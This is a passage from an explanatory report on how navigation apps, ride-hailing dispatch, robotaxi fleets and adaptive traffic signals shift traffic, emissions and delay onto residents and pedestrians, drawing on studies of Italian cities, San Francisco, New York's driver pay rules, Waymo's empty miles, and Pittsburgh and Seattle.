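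| City | Fall in road segments used when everyone follows the app | Share of CO₂ on highways and main roads, nobody using it | Same share, everyone using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 11.8–14.3% | 17.6% | 36.3% |
| Milan | 3.8–6.9% | 9.9% | 26.4% |
| Rome | 9.7–14.3% | 26.0% | 33.7% |

The ranges cover the different navigation services. Highways and main roads make up only about 6 percent of each network. Here the apps concentrated traffic on main roads, contrary to the usual complaint that they spread it into side streets, and the smaller streets ended up with a smaller share of the emissions. Drivers used more of the network than before only at low adoption, and by about 1 percent at most. If this is right, apps help some residents of side streets and harm people who live beside main roads. Those people are also non-users, but they seldom come up in disputes about cut-through traffic.

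The apps' effect on total emissions varied by city. In heavy traffic in Milan, Google Maps and TomTom cut CO₂ by 19 to 22 percent when every driver used them. In Rome, every service cut emissions at first, but at high adoption Bing Maps raised them 9 percent above the level with no app. TomTom's eco-routing, which takes fuel consumption into account but still plans each trip separately, followed much the same pattern as the others.

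These simulations can't show what happens on a road like Hall Lane in Connecticut on the day of a crash. The researchers requested routes for future dates, so that the services would use typical traffic, and they excluded accidents and roadworks. They also had to leave out Waze and Apple Maps, which had no public interface for requesting routes.

The results also depend on what drivers do without an app. In Cornacchia and colleagues' Italian simulations, these drivers choose routes using travel times distorted by up to a factor of five, so they take many small streets that an app would avoid. Results were similar with maximum distortions of three and seven. In Keimer and colleagues' model of Interstate 210, most drivers without an app stay on the freeway, and apps spread them onto other roads. A commuter with a favourite back route resembles the drivers in the Italian simulations, while a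 tourist on the Brenner motorway is more like those in the Californian model. The same app may therefore reduce traffic on some side streets and increase it on others.

Google's study of Salt Lake City measured effects only on the drivers it rerouted. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021) simulated a day in December 2020, with 82,500 to 137,000 trips an hour on 45,000 road segments. The simulation started with the routes drivers had taken, according to phone location records, then moved a random group of drivers onto the fastest routes. The size of the group matched the number of trips that used Google Maps for guidance. These drivers saved 6.5 percent of their travel time and 1.7 percent of their CO₂ emissions on average. Those whose route changed saved 12.5 percent and 3.4 percent.

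The paper could underestimate the savings, because some of the original routes may already have come from an app. It gives no results for the other drivers and doesn't list the roads that gained traffic. The simulation would have been a poor guide to individual streets, since its vehicle counts at 5 p.m. typically differed by 35 percent from the city's sensor counts. Arora and colleagues expected greater benefits once traffic returned to its level before the pandemic. The results for Rome are a reason to doubt that heavier traffic brings greater benefits everywhere, especially where most drivers use an app.

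Bagabaldo, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics*, simulated traffic in which some drivers changed route mid-trip on an app's advice and others kept to the fastest route they knew. Traffic flowed better when 30 to 60 percent of drivers took the advice. They also modelled congestion as an infection that spreads between roads, which can then recover. Congestion spread least, relative to recovery, when 40 percent of drivers used an app. In the Italian cities, the environmental benefits of most services ran out when between 60 and 80 percent of drivers used them, so the best share seems to depend on the road network and on what one measures. Bagabaldo and colleagues measured only effects on drivers, namely speed, delay and queues.

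### What more traffic does to people on a street

In 1972, the urban designer Donald Appleyard and Mark Lintell published the best-known study of living with traffic. They interviewed residents of three similar San Francisco streets that carried about 2,000, 8,000 and 16,000 vehicles a day. People on the quietest street had about three times as many friends on their street, and twice as many acquaintances, as people on the busiest. Hart and Parkhurst repeated the study on three streets in Bristol, England, in 2011 and found that residents of the busiest street had less than a quarter as many local friends as residents of the quietest.

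Neither study followed a street as its traffic changed. Families may avoid busy streets, and people who plan to stay only briefly may mind them less, so who lives there could explain part of the difference. The streets studied also had far more traffic than many of the roads in dispute. Even Appleyard's quiet street carried more than ten times the normal traffic of Hall Lane. More direct evidence comes from a 2020 study by Kingham, Curl and Banwell, which Schade and colleagues cite. It found that residents were happier and got on better with their neighbours when a street closed to through traffic.

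Added traffic raises noise most on quiet streets. If the cars are similar and drive at the same speed, the average sound level rises by 10 × log₁₀(new traffic ÷ old traffic) decibels. An increase from 10 cars an hour to 100 adds 10 decibels, which most people hear as roughly twice as loud. The same 90 cars add less than half a decibel to a road that already carries 1,000 an hour. Assigning every car a fixed harm *h* therefore underestimates the harm from the first cars diverted onto a quiet street. For the same reason, spreading traffic across several quiet streets can disturb more people than leaving it on a main road.

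Air pollution depends on how cars move as well as how many there are. *Who Breathes the Detour?* (Zeiter, Riehl and Kouvelas, 2026) cites a simulation of a Madrid roundabout in which stop-and-go traffic emitted 43 percent more nitrogen oxides than free-flowing traffic on the same route. So a queue on a side street is worse for its residents than the same number of cars passing through freely. The paper also cites evidence that pollution from busy roads is detectable about 500 metres away, that people who live near heavy traffic have higher rates of dementia, and that children who live near it have higher rates of respiratory symptoms. These findings concern years of exposure, so they are a poor guide to the effects on a street that fills up for an hour on some Saturdays.

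Zeiter and colleagues then simulated traffic pollution outside homes in six Swiss villages on the way to the Gotthard road tunnel. For safety, the tunnel admits at most 1,000 vehicle units an hour in each direction, with a lorry counting as three. When a queue forms on the motorway, some drivers switch to the road through the villages. The researchers compared a busy Saturday in July 2024 with a quiet Wednesday in November. Traffic pollution per resident was substantially higher on the Saturday in Wassen, Silenen and Gurtnellen, where the detour passes close to homes. In Schattdorf, the largest village, it was about the same on both days, because residents' own weekday trips offset the lack of detour traffic.

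In the Schattdorf study, nitrogen dioxide at people's homes fell when 5 percent of vehicles could recalculate their route every six minutes. But these vehicles were already in the village and only switched between its streets, so this doesn't show that residents benefit when apps send drivers off the motorway. The result comes from one run and a single evening hour, and rerouting more vehicles brought no further improvement. The researchers did not check their results against measurements in the valley, and their main model leaves out wind. The study also does not separate drivers who left the motorway on an app's advice from those who left because they saw the queue.

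Schade and colleagues quote a figure from the Guardian that pedestrians are 17 percent more likely to be killed or seriously injured per vehicle mile on minor roads than on major ones. The figure compares types of road and does not measure how streets changed after apps arrived. If it also holds for diverted cars, a driver who leaves a main road for side streets increases the danger to pedestrians unless the shortcut is at least about 15 percent shorter.

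### Which claims the evidence supports

An app can send enough drivers off a highway to block a local road, as happened with the false closures. A lasting increase in traffic makes a street worse to live on, though the size of the harm is uncertain and there is less evidence on short surges. A town cannot yet claim that apps have raised traffic on side streets in general, because the British counts are too uncertain and the Italian simulations suggest the opposite for an ordinary morning.

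Showing that an app has increased traffic on a particular street requires a count from before the increase began, and most towns don't have one. The company that runs the app could still measure its current effect by leaving the street out of its recommendations in randomly chosen weeks while the town counts the cars. The average difference between the two sets of weeks would show how much traffic the app adds, including any change in other drivers' behavior. It would not include traffic from drivers who learned the shortcut from the app and now take it from memory.

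## Ride-hailing dispatch and the traffic it adds

A routing app mostly guides drivers who would have made the trip anyway. A ride-hailing company such as Uber or Lyft also influences how many cars wait on the streets and where they go between passengers, so it can add traffic as well as redirect it.

### How dispatch works

The simplest dispatch rule gives each rider the nearest idle car as soon as the request arrives. Many systems use batch matching instead. *Online Relocating and Matching of Ride-Hailing Services* (2023) describes this as collecting waiting riders and empty cars for a few seconds, then matching them all together while ignoring pairs that are too far apart.

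Suppose car X is two minutes from Ana and three from Ben, while car Y is four minutes from Ana and nine from Ben. If Ana asks first and gets the nearest car, she waits two minutes and Ben waits nine. If the app batches their requests, it sends Y to Ana and X to Ben. Ana waits two minutes longer, but the total wait falls from 11 minutes to 7.

The system has to score each possible match, and it can use measures other than pickup time. *A multi-functional simulation platform for on-demand ride service operations* (2023) gives immediate revenue as an example. If two riders request the only free car, a system that maximizes revenue will send it to the one with the more expensive trip, even if the other is closer. The set of matches that scores best now can also leave cars in the wrong places ten minutes later. The method in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Vehicle Dispatching in Dynamic Car-Hailing*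 (2021) therefore chooses matches using predictions of how many riders will appear in each area and how many drivers will finish a trip there.

When a car has been idle for longer than a set limit, the system in *LLM-ODDR* (2025) sends it to a nearby area where requests are expected. In *Idle vehicle repositioning for dynamic ride-sharing*, Pouls, Meyer and Ahuja (2020) noted that drivers often decided for themselves where to wait, and proposed a program that repositions cars to cover as much of the forecast demand as possible while keeping the drives short. The program counts the time cars spend repositioning, which is a cost to the operator, but not the delay those cars cause to anyone else.

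### Shorter waits and more empty miles

A hypothetical town on a 12-mile ring road gets 12 ride requests an hour from random points along the road. Idle cars spread out evenly and keep moving at 12 miles an hour. With three idle cars, the nearest is on average one mile, or five minutes, from the rider. Doubling the number of idle cars halves that distance.

| Idle cars at any moment | Average wait | Miles driven to pickups, per hour | Miles driven while idle, per hour | Total empty miles, per hour |
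|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 min | 12 | 36 | 48 |
| 6 | 2.5 min | 6 | 72 | 78 |
| 12 | 1.25 min | 3 | 144 | 147 |

Going from three idle cars to six saves riders a combined 30 minutes of waiting every hour and adds 30 empty miles. Going from six to twelve saves only another 15 minutes and adds 69 empty miles.

A company that pays its drivers only for trips has little reason to stop at six cars. Adding more shortens riders' waits, while the burden falls on drivers, who are unpaid when idle, and on everyone else on the ring road, who is delayed. If the idle cars parked instead, a larger fleet would reduce empty miles, because cars would drive empty only to reach a pickup, and that drive would be shorter. But the parked cars would take up spaces that nearby residents may want.

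### San Francisco before and after Uber and Lyft

San Francisco's traffic slowed sharply between 2010 and 2016, while Uber and Lyft grew from almost nothing to 15 percent of vehicle trips within the city. Over the same years, the population rose from 805,000 to 876,000 and the number of jobs from 545,000 to 703,000. Erhardt, Roy and colleagues (2019) set out to separate the effects of these changes in *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?*

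The researchers started with the city's travel model, which simulates residents' daily trips. This version didn't include ride-hailing because its makers had calibrated it to 2010. The researchers gave it the population, jobs and roads of 2016 to estimate how much traffic the city would have had without Uber and Lyft. To measure ride-hailing, they used six weeks of data from the interfaces behind the two apps, which gave the position of every available car every five seconds. A car disappeared from the data when its driver accepted a ride and reappeared after the drop-off, so each gap indicated a trip.

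The researchers then compared measured speeds in 2010 and 2016 on about 1,450 stretches of road at up to five times of day. Traffic had slowed more than growth alone would predict, especially where and when ride-hailing was busy.

| Change from 2010 to 2016 | Estimate without ride-hailing | With ride-hailing |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle miles | +7% | +13% |
| Hours of delay | +22% | +62% |
| Average speed | −4% | −13% |

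Delay here means time lost compared with driving on a clear road. On these figures, ride-hailing caused about 64 percent of the added delay. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority took part in the research. Its earlier report, *TNCs and Congestion* (2018), put the share at 51 percent, which still makes ride-hailing the largest single cause.

Delay grew much faster than mileage partly because an extra car causes more delay on a street that is already full. Pickups and drop-offs also added delay. On major roads, each one disrupted the kerb lane for an average of 145 seconds, although a passenger needs only about a minute to get in or out. The estimates imply that each ride-hailing car on a street replaced only 0.31 other cars.

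Uber's representatives suggested that deliveries or tourism might explain the slowdown. Erhardt and colleagues calculated that the extra tourists could have added at most 1 percent to trips within the city. They had no data to test the effect of online shopping, though delivery vans would have had to crowd the same streets at the same hours as Uber and Lyft to produce this pattern. The speed data left out many local roads, so the study provides strong evidence about busy streets but little about quiet ones.

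### Why other studies disagree

Li, Hong and Zhang concluded in 2016 that congestion fell in American urban areas after Uber arrived. Erhardt and colleagues object that the study used yearly figures for whole metropolitan areas up to 2014, which hide what happens downtown, and recorded only whether Uber was present, which misses its later growth. These limits could explain why the study missed an increase, but they don't explain why it found a decrease. Uber may have slightly reduced driving across large areas while the service was small, then added to traffic in city centres once it was big.

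The other disagreements are mostly about what passengers would have done without ride-hailing. A 2016 study for New York's mayor found that ride-hailing had not driven the city's recent rise in congestion, but this finding relied on a projection that ride-hailing trips would largely replace yellow-taxi trips. In the surveys that Erhardt and colleagues cite, 43 to 61 percent of ride-hailing trips replaced public transport, walking or cycling, or would not have happened at all. A simulation of Lisbon found large benefits from shared rides, but it assumed that everyone took part and that one system controlled all the cars. In surveys that measured sharing, shared rides made up 13 to 20 percent of all rides, and some of those carried no second passenger.

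### New York puts a price on idle time

New York City used drivers' pay to change the companies' incentives. A study had found that 85 percent of drivers for the biggest companies earned less than the equivalent of the minimum wage, as the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission (2025) recalled at a hearing. In February 2019 the commission introduced a minimum payment for each trip:

minimum pay = (rate per mile × miles + rate per minute × minutes) ÷ *U*

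Here *U* is the utilization rate, the share of drivers' logged-in time spent with a passenger in the car. In an example from the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025), drivers are logged in for two million hours and carry passengers for one million, so *U* is 50 percent and a company must pay the driver $40 for a trip worth $20 at the basic rates. Companies therefore owe more for each trip when drivers spend more time waiting.

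The commission wanted the companies to keep drivers busy, mainly by signing up only as many as passengers needed. It also hoped for more shared rides. Instead, the companies kept adding drivers, and shared rides fell by about 95 percent, although the pandemic probably explains some of the drop. In 2019 and again in 2024, the companies raised *U* by locking drivers out of the apps, sometimes mid-shift.

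Suppose drivers are logged in for 10,000 hours and carry passengers for 5,000 of them. If the apps lock them out for 1,000 of the idle hours, *U* rises from 50 to 55.6 percent, even though passengers take exactly the same trips. The locked-out drivers may still be sitting in their cars or working for the other company. Transport Topics' *NYC Sets Smaller Driver Pay Raise After Uber, Lyft Resistance* explains that the lockouts made drivers look busier on paper, which let the companies avoid paying for their downtime.

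The details of the formula made this more tempting. Under the version in force until 2025, the companies could use a *U* of 58 percent if the previous year's actual figure was at least 53 percent; otherwise, they had to use the actual figure. A drop from 53 to 52.9 percent would therefore have raised the minimum for a $20 trip from $34.48 to $37.81. And because *U* was calculated for all the companies together, a company that turned new drivers away would have shared the benefit with its competitor.

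### Caps on cars and on cruising

The city also limits the number of ride-hailing cars. It stopped issuing most new licences for them in 2018, and in its February 2025 review the commission decided to issue new licences only for wheelchair-accessible vehicles. The cap applies to vehicles, so companies can still sign up drivers who rent a licensed car, and the commission says the cap has expanded the rental market. The cap also doesn't affect where the existing cars go.

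In 2019 the commission addressed empty driving directly with a third rule, which limited the share of time ride-hailing cars could spend without passengers in the busiest part of Manhattan. Uber sued, and that December a state judge struck the limit down as arbitrary. The pay formula survived a similar challenge from Lyft because the court found that facts and analysis supported it.

The current rules took effect on 1 August 2025, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Driver Pay (High-Volume For-Hire Vehicles)* (2025). They set *U* at 53.3 percent for the time-based part of the pay. For the distance-based part, they use the share of miles driven with a passenger, set at 68.5 percent. Both figures come from a year without lockouts, and the commission can change them only through a public rulemaking. When the rules were adopted, drivers earned at least $29.07 for a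 7.5-mile, 30-minute trip, before any later adjustment for inflation.

A company must now give a driver 72 hours' notice before locking them out for a day, and must keep the app open to a driver for 16 hours after letting them log in. Both rules have exceptions for misconduct and licensing problems, and each violation carries a $500 fine. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission (2025) proposed a further change that summer to the rate for trips that end outside the city, and the change took effect in September. One commenter on the commission's *Driver Minimum Pay Rule Amendment* (2025) complained that the basic per-mile pay had dropped from $1.41 to $1.24, while pay per minute rose by only 10 percent.

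Holding *U* constant removes most of the reward for lockouts, but also the reward for having fewer idle cars. A company that halved its drivers' waiting time would owe the same for each trip until the commission changed the numbers. The formula was never a very good measure of traffic, because it used time, and a driver waiting in a parking space counted the same as one circling the block. The new distance measure distinguishes the two, so it would be the better basis for a rule against cruising. Neither version charges for the road space itself, as the city's congestion charge does.

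### Robotaxis without passengers

Waymo, the robotaxi company that belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, has to report its mileage to the California Public Utilities Commission. In *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, Abdelhalim analysed its reports from August 2023 to December 2025, which cover 13.8 million trips and 86 million miles. The cars had a passenger on board for only about 54 percent of those miles and drove the other 40 million or so empty. One might have expected fewer empty miles, because a robotaxi company decides where every car goes and has no driver to pay or lock out, and an idle car still ties up its money or its partners'.

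The share of miles driven with a passenger rose from 36 percent in the first month to between 55 and 57 percent by mid-2025, then leveled off. Empty miles per trip fell from 5.1 to 2.8, and the average wait between trips fell to about 18 minutes. Drives to pickups made up a steadily smaller share of total miles, as they do in the ring-road example when the fleet grows. The share of miles that cars drove while waiting or repositioning fluctuated without a clear trend. Meanwhile, the number of trips grew by an average of 15 percent a month, so total empty mileage kept rising even though empty miles per trip fell.

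By some estimates, human-driven services don't do much better. Abdelhalim cites one in which more than 40 percent of their miles are empty. New York's figure of 68.5 percent with a passenger implies 31.5 percent without, though New York is denser than most of Waymo's territory. San Francisco's 2016 figure was 20 percent without a passenger, but it probably leaves out the drive to the pickup, since cars disappeared from the data once their drivers accepted a ride.

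Empty miles also seem to counteract robotaxi companies' safety claims, a critic named Zipper told Streetsblog California (2026). A robotaxi that carries passengers for 55 percent of its miles drives about 1.8 miles for every mile with a passenger. It therefore makes the streets safer than if the passenger had driven their own car the same distance only if its crash rate per mile is less than 55 percent of the private car's. That standard is demanding but not impossible to meet, and the disadvantage mostly disappears when the comparison is with an Uber that has a similar share of empty miles.

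### Empty cars on quiet streets

In spring 2026, empty Waymos began driving into a cul-de-sac on Battleview Drive in northwest Atlanta, turning round and leaving. One resident told WSB-TV that about 50 had come through between 6 and 7 one morning. If that is right, in one hour the street got about a third of the traffic Hall Lane normally gets in a day. Nobody seems to have made a proper count, and the station's crew saw only one Waymo around mid-morning, with a person in the driver's seat. Residents' videos do show them driving through one after another. When someone put a child-safety sign in the road, eight of the cars got stuck trying to turn round.

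Waymo said it had worked with its fleet partner to fix the routing (Bernabe, 2026, *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac*). The company told FOX 5 Atlanta (*Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street*) that its cars wait in busy areas so they can respond quickly to demand, but it didn't explain why they had gone to this street.

Waymo's parking in Westchester, a Los Angeles neighbourhood near the airport, looks less like an error. ABC7 Los Angeles reported in *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents* (2026) that the cars were parking on residential streets between trips. Chuck Hudson, a resident, said they came to the front of his house six to twelve times a day, sometimes at 1 or 2 a.m., and that their headlights and reversing alarms reached his bedroom. Another resident said they took already scarce parking spaces.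 A third didn't mind them because they usually left quickly.

Waymo replied that parking between trips reduces congestion, saves energy and gets cars to riders faster. Waymo may well be right, because a parked car adds no miles. But riders and other drivers get these benefits, while residents of the streets where the cars wait lose sleep. Councilmember Traci Park said the practice broke city law, and later said Waymo had agreed to stop it throughout Westchester.

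These complaints are much easier to check than complaints about navigation apps, because an empty Waymo comes down a street only when the company's software sends it there. The company can also stop sending cars there without persuading any drivers. In both cases, though, it acted only after residents complained, and those on Battleview Drive said they went to officials and a television station after getting no reply from Waymo.

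### Who has power over robotaxis

Most American cities can't order a robotaxi company to keep its empty cars off a street. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles licenses the vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission licenses the passenger service. Rubio-Cornejo (2025), who ran Los Angeles's transport department, told the city council in *Laws and Regulations Governing the Use of Autonomous Vehicles* that cities can't issue permits for either. The department could ask Waymo to avoid certain areas during events, Rubio-Cornejo wrote, but couldn't confirm that the company fully complied. A 2024 state bill would have let cities of more than 250,000 people write their own rules, but its author withdrew it. Airports have more power than city councils because they can set conditions for commercial vehicles on their property.

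Los Angeles also lacks the information it would need. Its transport department wants each vehicle's location, mileage and idle time, but the state's published reports are heavily redacted. Abdelhalim could add up California's empty miles from the monthly totals, though nobody outside the company can tell from them which streets those miles were on.

Georgia is in a similar position. State law broadly permits autonomous vehicles, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026), and SaportaReport describes Atlanta's power to intervene as limited. *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis* (Pickar, 2026) reported in July that none of the 12 American cities with robotaxis could regulate them, and that more than 16 states had passed laws overriding city rules. Portland, Oregon, was trying to act before the cars arrived. Its councillors discussed limits on fleet size,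 mandatory data sharing and a per-mile fee, which could make the company pay for empty miles. They wanted the rules in place before the state legislature met in 2027, because they expected a bill that could override city rules.

California regulators have both expanded and restricted where Waymo's robotaxis can drive. In August 2026 the state allowed Waymo to expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and to start service in Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). In November the Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" after several incidents (Kelety 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then paused freeway driving nationwide. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 areas, including Los Angeles and the Bay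 Area (Aguilar Prieto 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Local officials have had to ask the state for help. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that San Francisco's mayor did so after Waymos made traffic worse on 4 July. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that San Diego's transport officials called for more local control after the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station. The ban gives cities another reason to want local control, since a Waymo that can't take the freeway has to make the same trip on city streets.

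## Traffic signals that adapt to cars, and the people they do not detect

Most American cities have little say over where robotaxis drive, but they usually run the traffic lights. The public agency that sets the goals for those lights is accountable to pedestrians as well as drivers. But the adaptive signals that Pittsburgh and Seattle installed detected cars automatically, while pedestrians had to press a button.

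### What a signal controller decides

Engineers set three main quantities when they time traffic lights. The cycle length is how long the lights take to serve every direction once. The green split is how the green time in a cycle is divided between the directions. The offset is the delay between the start of green at one junction and at the next. A car going 25 miles an hour covers 380 feet in about ten seconds, so a ten-second offset lets a group of cars pass through two junctions that far apart without stopping, though it may stop cars coming the other way.

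Many traffic signals repeat a fixed timing plan, perhaps with a different one for rush hour. Actuated signals extend or skip a green depending on whether a detector registers a car. Adaptive signals keep recalculating their timings.

### How Surtrac schedules cars

Surtrac, an adaptive system from Carnegie Mellon University, began controlling the traffic signals at nine junctions in Pittsburgh's East Liberty neighbourhood in 2012. *SURTRAC*, a 2013 paper by the system's developers, Smith, Barlow and colleagues, describes how it sets the signals using video cameras, which count passing vehicles and check ten times a second whether one is standing in the detection zone. Cameras at the exits of one junction also give the next junction early notice of approaching cars.

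A computer at each junction predicts arrivals over the next two minutes and groups the vehicles into clusters, such as a queue at the stop line or a platoon still on its way. It then treats each cluster as a job and the junction as a machine that can process one job at a time. The best schedule is the order that causes the least total delay to vehicles.

Suppose ten cars on a main road need ten seconds of green to clear, and three cars on a side road need six. If the main road goes first, the three cars wait ten seconds, which makes 30 car-seconds of delay. If the side road goes first, the ten cars wait six seconds, which makes 60, so the program sends the main road first. With more clusters of cars, there are too many possible orders to check one by one. The program builds each order a cluster at a time, and when two partial orders have served the same clusters and ended on the same green,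 it keeps only the one with less delay.

The computer sends the start of the schedule to the ordinary signal controller, which still enforces minimum green times and other safety limits. The computer also sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the cars heading their way. It can recalculate the schedule as often as once a second.

The total is only a proxy, even for drivers' delay. *TuSeRACT* (2018) points out that the cameras can't show which cars are about to turn, so Surtrac calculates the delay for the expected number of cars making each movement. This result differs from the expected delay because a queue of ten cars causes more than twice the delay of a queue of five.

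Smith and colleagues tested the pilot by driving its 12 busiest routes, 13 times under the old timings in March 2012 and 13 times under Surtrac in June. Travel time fell by 26 percent, waiting time by 41 percent and the number of stops by 31 percent. Emissions, which they estimated from fuel use, fell by 21 percent. These effects are large, but they come from the system's own developers and a small number of runs. In the morning, the late afternoon and the evening, four of the 12 routes got worse on at least some measures. The test did not include pedestrians.

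SCOOT and SCATS are older, more centralized adaptive systems that many cities use. SCOOT optimizes timings with equations of traffic flow, while SCATS selects from a library of timing plans (Poudel, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning*). Max-pressure control gives the green to the movement with the greatest "pressure", which is the difference between traffic density on the lanes entering a junction and on those leaving it (Zhang, Nassir and colleagues, 2026, *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity*). A long queue with an empty road ahead therefore goes first. In their usual form, all three methods base their calculations on vehicle traffic, so a crowd waiting at the kerb doesn't affect them.

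### Waiting at the kerb in Pittsburgh and Seattle

Popular Science's *The future of open city streets could start with smarter traffic lights* reported that people on foot and on bicycles in Pittsburgh noticed they were waiting longer at corners while cars idled less. The article attributed the longer waits to the detectors, which were mostly cameras trained on vehicles. Pedestrians had to press a button and wait for the system to respond, and one person told The Pitt News, a student newspaper, that this just encouraged people to jaywalk (*Traffic signals get smart*). Neither article gives a measured waiting time, so the size of the effect is unknown.

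The developers acknowledged the problem. They had listed better service for pedestrians among their planned improvements in 2013, and USDOT's *Surtrac for the People* (2018) describes plans for pedestrian-friendly extensions once the network had grown to 50 junctions. The city requested the upgrade, which was designed to coordinate the traffic lights better with the walk signals. Carnegie Mellon University's *Surtrac 2.0* predicted from a preliminary analysis that walk time would increase by 20 to 70 percent at each junction. If that forecast was right, the original system could have given pedestrians a good deal more walk time than it did.

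Seattle had similar trouble when it switched on SCOOT along the Mercer Street corridor in spring 2017. The system detected cars through wire loops in the road, but it detected pedestrians only if they pressed a button. *Adaptive Signal System Kicks Pedestrians To The Curb* (Ostrow, 2017) reported that the lights sometimes skipped the walk signal for two or more cycles and that people waited more than three minutes to cross. The article sides with residents, but city officials joined a walking tour on which a large group waited several minutes at one corner.

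The city reported that the average eastbound car trip along Mercer became 18 seconds faster in the morning and 2.7 minutes faster in the evening, while westbound trips became slower. Its evaluation didn't measure pedestrian delay, so the city couldn't tell whether the eastbound gain outweighed any added delay for people on foot. After the tour, officials said they were willing to stop the lights from skipping walk signals and to include pedestrians in future evaluations.

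Routing apps leave out people who never asked for a service. At these junctions it was almost the reverse. The system detected drivers automatically and gave them a green, but pedestrians had to ask for one because it did not detect them without their help.

### One junction, counted two ways

Better detection would not be enough if the system still minimized the delay to vehicles. In an invented example, a junction has a 60-second signal cycle. In each cycle, 30 cars with one occupant each arrive on the main street, and a bus with 40 passengers arrives on the side street. Another 12 people arrive on foot to cross the main street, which they can do while the side street has a green light. Everyone arrives at a random moment. The example ignores yellow lights and the bus driver.

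A person who arrives on red waits half the red on average. The chance of arriving on red is the red time divided by the cycle, so

average wait = red² ÷ (2 × cycle)

Let *s* be the side street's green in seconds, which is also the main street's red. If *M* is the number counted on the main street and *S* the number counted on the side street, the total delay per cycle is

*D*(*s*) = [*M* × *s*² + *S* × (60 − *s*)²] ÷ 120

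This is lowest when *s* = 60 × *S* ÷ (*M* + *S*), so each street should get green time in proportion to what the system counts there. If it counts vehicles, the side street has one of the 31 vehicles and gets two seconds. If it counts people, the side street has 52 of the 82 people and gets 38 seconds.

No city would allow a two-second green there, because people need time to cross. *Pedestrian Control Features* (2026), from California's transport department, Caltrans, recommends a walk signal of at least seven seconds, followed by enough time to finish crossing at 3.5 feet per second. A street 63 feet wide takes 18 seconds to cross at that speed, so the minimum is 25 seconds. With this constraint, the best split for vehicles becomes 35 seconds for the main street and 25 for the side street.

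| Green, main street / side street | Total delay to 31 vehicles | Total delay to 82 people | Average wait to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 / 2 (fewest vehicle-seconds) | 29 s | 1,459 s | 28 s |
| 35 / 25 (the same, with time to cross) | 166 s | 687 s | 10 s |
| 22 / 38 (fewest person-seconds) | 365 s | 571 s | 4 s |

Moving from the second split to the third more than doubles the delay to vehicles but cuts the delay to people by 17 percent. An engineer whose software measures only vehicle delay would think the change was a serious mistake.

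The example leaves out two effects that partly offset each other. Cars at the back of a queue lose extra time while it clears, and pedestrians can start crossing only during the early part of the green. If the main street has four lanes and each lets a car through every two seconds, including both effects shifts the best split for people from 22/38 to about 24/36.

The pedestrians do well here mainly because they cross at the same time as the bus. Without the bus, they would be 12 people out of 42, and the formula would give the side street 17 seconds. If the bus were on the main street with the cars, the formula would give the side street only nine seconds. In both cases the pedestrians would get just the 25-second minimum that the constraint guarantees. So counting each person equally can still leave a small group waiting, and deciding whether to give some people more weight requires an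 ethical judgment.

### Long cycles and crossing on red

The minimum crossing time sets the shortest green pedestrians can get, but it does not limit how long they wait for it. The wait depends heavily on the cycle length. Engineers often prefer long cycles because every change of lights wastes a few seconds, so fewer changes let more cars through.

NACTO's *Signal Cycle Lengths*, guidance from an association of city transport officials, describes a signal that gives a major street 96 seconds of green and a minor street 24. By the formula above, someone who arrives on the minor street waits 38 seconds on average. NACTO then shortens the cycle to 60 seconds by cutting only the major street's green, to 36 seconds, and the average wait drops to 11 seconds. For a pedestrian who may start only during a seven-second walk signal, the average wait falls from 53 seconds to 23.

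NACTO recommends signal cycles of 60 to 90 seconds in cities, and PEDSAFE's *Pedestrian Safety Guide and Countermeasure Selection System* similarly recommends cycles ideally under 90 seconds. The guide adds that fixed-time signals usually serve pedestrians best because the walk signal comes automatically, which complicates the case for adaptive control. However, *Development of Pedestrian Recall Versus Actuation Guidelines for Pedestrian Crossings* finds that automatic walk signals reduce pedestrian delay moderately but can also lengthen the cycle and delay everyone, including pedestrians. Requiring pedestrians to press a button does less harm on a wide road that few people cross than in the middle of a city.

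American engineers have traditionally timed signals to minimize delay to motor vehicles, with minimal attention to people walking or cycling, according to the National Academies' *Traffic Signal Control Strategies for Pedestrians and Bicyclists* (2022). The engineering firm Kittelson, which helped write that guidebook, says in *Signal Timing for Pedestrians and Bicyclists* that the usual timing software doesn't calculate pedestrian delay. A junction can therefore have an average vehicle delay of 20 seconds and an average pedestrian delay of 80 seconds without anyone noticing. Regulations are stricter in Germany, the UK and China, which have rules on treating pedestrians' delay equitably with drivers', according to *The Real Deal* (2022), a review of research on learned signal control.

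Long waits also affect safety, because people stop obeying the signal. According to an older American highway manual cited by Kittelson, very high non-compliance can be expected once the average wait passes 60 seconds. The threshold may be lower. In *Distractions or long waits?*, Miladi, Waygood and colleagues (2025) observed 4,711 pedestrians at 24 junctions in Montreal and Quebec City. After allowing for the number of lanes and other differences, the odds that someone would cross entirely on red were about a tenth as high where the wait was under 30 seconds as where it was longer.

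A study of junctions in Montreal and Quebec City recorded how often pedestrians crossed entirely on red. In Montreal, where most walk signals come automatically, 4 percent of the people observed did so. In Quebec City, where most pedestrians have to press a button and wait for the end of the traffic cycle, 26 percent did. People who obeyed the signal waited an average of 33 seconds in Montreal and 45 in Quebec City. A large gap between the cities remained after the researchers accounted for waiting time, so the wait can't fully explain the difference. Quebec City also stops cars in every direction while people cross, so pedestrians face a red signal while cars going their way have a green, which may tempt them to cross. The study compared different junctions, not the same junctions before and after a timing change. Still, it gives engineers who care only about safety a reason to count waiting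 time.

### Controllers that learn from a reward

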